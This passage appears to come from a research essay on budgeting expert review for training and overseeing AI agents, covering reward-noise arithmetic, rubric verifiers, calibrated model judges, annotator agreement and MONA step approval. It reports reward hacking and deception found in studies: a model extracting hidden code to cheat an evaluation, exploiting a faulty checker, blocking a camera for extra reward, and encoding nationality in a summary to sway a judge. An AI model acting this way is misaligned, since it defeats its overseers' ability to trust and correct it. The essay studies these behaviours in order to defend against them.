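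This measure can be used to compare fast and careful review. For example, 400 verdicts with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 are worth about 196 perfect ones. If the expert spends 5 minutes per episode instead of 15, and both error rates rise to 0.3, the resulting 1,200 verdicts are worth 192, so reviewing three times as fast roughly breaks even.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to have three experts vote on every training episode. If each expert is wrong 15 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 6 per cent of the time. But 400 reviews then cover only 133 episodes and provide as much information as about 103 perfect verdicts, compared with 196 if each review covers a different episode. Repeated reviews make more sense when new episodes are expensive, or when the verdicts will be used as a standard for testing other judges.

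*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of wrong rewards in language-model training and finds the same factor in the theory. Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 76 to 72 per cent, although another model collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped.

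The formula fails when the agent can learn to cause the error. In an arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reached 0.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 per cent with a correct checker. An expert who tends to believe a confident closing summary makes a similar error. The error may be rare at first, but training will favour agents that write such summaries. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of this problem for agents on long tasks, so how large it is there is unknown.

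### Judging the result or the conduct

Experts who give a verdict also have to specify what they are judging. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

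| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. But the choice of rule changes the estimate at least twenty-fold, far more than a few careless verdicts could. A trainer who rewards only the result would also reward the cheating.

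Less dramatic cases are common. In an example from *Annotrace* (2026), a team of agents answers a question correctly after eight wasted search cycles and a check that one agent's own reasoning contradicts. An agent can also do everything right and still fail because it reaches a login page and was never given the password.

The simplest remedy is to ask the expert to judge the result and the agent's conduct separately. This adds little work if the expert reads the whole episode anyway. If automatic tests check the result reliably, the expert can spend all their time on the conduct. Separate judgments also let the overseer decide whether good conduct should compensate for a bad result, whereas a single combined score would leave that decision to each reviewer.

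### Rubrics for agent episodes

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most detailed rubric systems, the Universal Verifier, which scores agents that use websites. A language model writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the episode, so it can't tailor the criteria to what the agent did. For each criterion, the system picks out the most relevant screenshots and awards points based on them. It then looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra purchase. The conduct score is the share of available points that the agent earned, excluding criteria that turned out not to apply. The system also gives a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

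The two scores often differ. When the system graded a GPT-5 agent on about 600 tasks from one benchmark, 64 per cent of the episodes passed on conduct and 40 per cent passed on the result.

The next table compares result verdicts with expert verdicts on 140 episodes. The last column uses the inverse-square rule, which treats the errors as random.

| System and model | Bad episodes passed | Good episodes failed | Episodes needed, relative to perfect verdicts |
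|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 10 times |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 4.7 times |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 4.9 times |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 7.7 times |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 2.2 times |

Giving the older systems a newer model made them stricter but still left them much less informative, so the design matters more than the model. The 1 per cent figure is probably optimistic, because the developers used these 140 episodes to improve the system. On 106 episodes labelled by outside annotators, the system passed 8 per cent of the bad ones and failed 31 per cent of the good ones, which raises the multiple to 2.7.

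Rubrics take a lot of expert time, but most of that time is only needed once. One expert spent three weeks and ran 32 experiments to build the Universal Verifier. An AI research agent that started without the expert's prompts got about 70 per cent of the way to the expert's result in a day. When the agent started from the expert's finished version, it improved that version. The agent made mostly small, cautious edits, so the expert's time seems to have been most valuable for the overall design.

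The main objection is that a rubric can reward the wrong things, and a more accurate grader won't fix that. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical study in which training with a weak judge raised the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly from 39 to 65 per cent. A strong judge prevented the rise, but other judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 per cent of prompts. Rosset and colleagues partly address the objection by checking separately for side effects, which no list of criteria can fully anticipate. But they tested their system only as a grader, not as a reward for training, so nobody has shown that it stays reliable when an agent is trained to score well on it. Rubric rewards have produced encouraging gains in mathematics, but solutions there have no side effects to check.

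### Model judges that experts calibrate

An overseer can use expert verdicts to measure a model judge's error rates and then let the judge grade every episode, rather than training on the expert verdicts directly. If the judge's error rates are a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, its verdicts on 10,000 episodes are about as useful as 4,900 perfect ones. The expert alone could grade only 400 episodes in 100 hours.

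Experts need to check the judge's critiques as well as its verdicts. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had model judges flag wrong steps in 225 episodes of customer service and data analysis. Three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, then marked every flag as correct, correctly placed but badly reasoned, or wrong. Marking took about 20 minutes per customer service episode and 30 per data analysis episode. On the 15 episodes that all three marked, their agreement beyond chance was 0.78. They accepted the location of about 88 per cent of the best judge's flags, but the reasoning for only about 65 per cent. An agent that learned from the written critiques would therefore get a poor explanation about a third of the time.

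The experts looked only at steps that a judge had flagged, so the study can't measure how many errors all the judges missed. Pisupati and colleagues chose this deliberately, because searching unflagged episodes would have meant going back to the original, slower job. But missed errors are the dangerous ones in training. In *Beyond Final Answers*, reviewers and the model judge agreed reasonably well on factual and procedural errors but only slightly on logical errors and wrong references, which suggests looking for missed errors in those last two categories.

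Calibration also goes out of date. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. An agent that improves during training could produce the same shift, so some expert time should be saved for later in training. That time is best spent checking episodes that the judge has passed. If half of all episodes are good, then with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, about 11 per cent of passes are wrong, and if a rises to 0.3, about 27 per cent are wrong. Among 50 checked passes, the expected number of wrong ones rises from about 6 to about 14, which is a large enough increase to notice.

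At 15 minutes per verdict, that check takes 12.5 hours. The overseer could therefore reasonably spend 60 of the 100 hours on the first calibration and run three such checks during training. The first calibration would produce 240 verdicts, and if half were on good episodes and half on bad ones, the overseer would know each error rate to within 3 or 4 percentage points (one standard error).

### How well people review long runs

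All of this treats the expert as the standard, but experts make mistakes. Rosset and colleagues had at least two outside annotators judge each of the 106 episodes, first alone and then with the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores in view. Alone, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 for results and 0.36 to 0.45 for conduct. They changed 17 per cent of their verdicts on results, nearly always from success to failure, after the system's reasoning drew their attention to something they had missed.

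Many of the changed verdicts were probably corrections, because a failure visible in a screenshot is easy to confirm once someone points it out. But the annotators may have changed their verdicts only because the system's explanation was persuasive, and the experiment had no control in which they saw a persuasive but wrong one. The safest arrangement is to record the expert's own verdict first, as this experiment did, and show the model's evidence afterwards.

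Agreement can be much higher. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators with a written list of pass-or-fail rules agreed in 89 to 99 per cent of episodes on whether the agent had completed its whole task, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88. Giving annotators the task's reference solution may also help. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026), who had the reference solution and access to the agent's working environment, reached a kappa of 0.73 on the harder question of which step was critical.

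People also tend to agree more on what went wrong than on how. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators matched the final label for the type of real-world harm in 80 to 88 per cent of unsafe episodes, but matched the label for how the agent failed in only 60 to 72 per cent. In Zhang and colleagues' LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators agreed on the responsible agent 66 per cent of the time, much more often than they agreed on the step. An overseer who wants to know which of several agents to retrain could therefore ask annotators to identify only the responsible agent.

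Expert annotations can be inconsistent even after careful review. Reviewers changed only 5 to 6 per cent of the steps they rechecked in *TRAIL*, but *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that *TRAIL*'s annotators had marked similar errors sometimes at the model's step and sometimes at the tool's, and that some of their written justifications contradicted the text they referred to. A judge could therefore find the right problem but be counted as wrong because it named the model's step where the annotator had marked the tool's.

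### Approving steps before the outcome is known

An overseer can also judge each action by whether it looks like a good idea, without waiting to see what it leads to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this into a training method, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

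$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step. It gains nothing from a step whose payoff comes from fooling the overseer later.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. With the same rewards, MONA scored lower during training but produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

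In another experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, but could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that agents given ordinary training used this trick in 91.5 per cent of episodes. Agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never used it, and completed the task as intended in 99.9 per cent of episodes.

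Approval of a step must not depend on what actually happens next. In a loan-application task, Farquhar and colleagues tried approving a step by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the episode and scoring the result. The agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, which swayed the frozen copy's decision. This is a serious problem for step rewards that come from restarts, such as Math-Shepherd's, because they also reward steps that lead to a pass by a trick.

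The main objection to MONA is lost performance, because an agent won't learn a brilliant move that no overseer would have approved, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and in 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They see it as a method for tasks where outcome scores are unreliable and undetected tricks would be harmful. MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that fits into a single step, such as code that hard-codes the expected answers.

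Perfect approval is also unrealistic, so Heath replaced it with a model trained on recorded examples. The best version never used the camera trick, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. This is weak evidence either way, because Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat.

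If a human overseer approved every step, at 1.2 to 2.7 minutes each, 100 hours would cover only 22 to 50 episodes of 100 steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can still judge accurately. For example, a software agent might submit a plan for its next 20 actions, so that the expert makes five decisions per episode instead of 100. But the agent could then carry out a longer trick within one approved block of actions, so blocks should be shorter where a mistake would do more damage.
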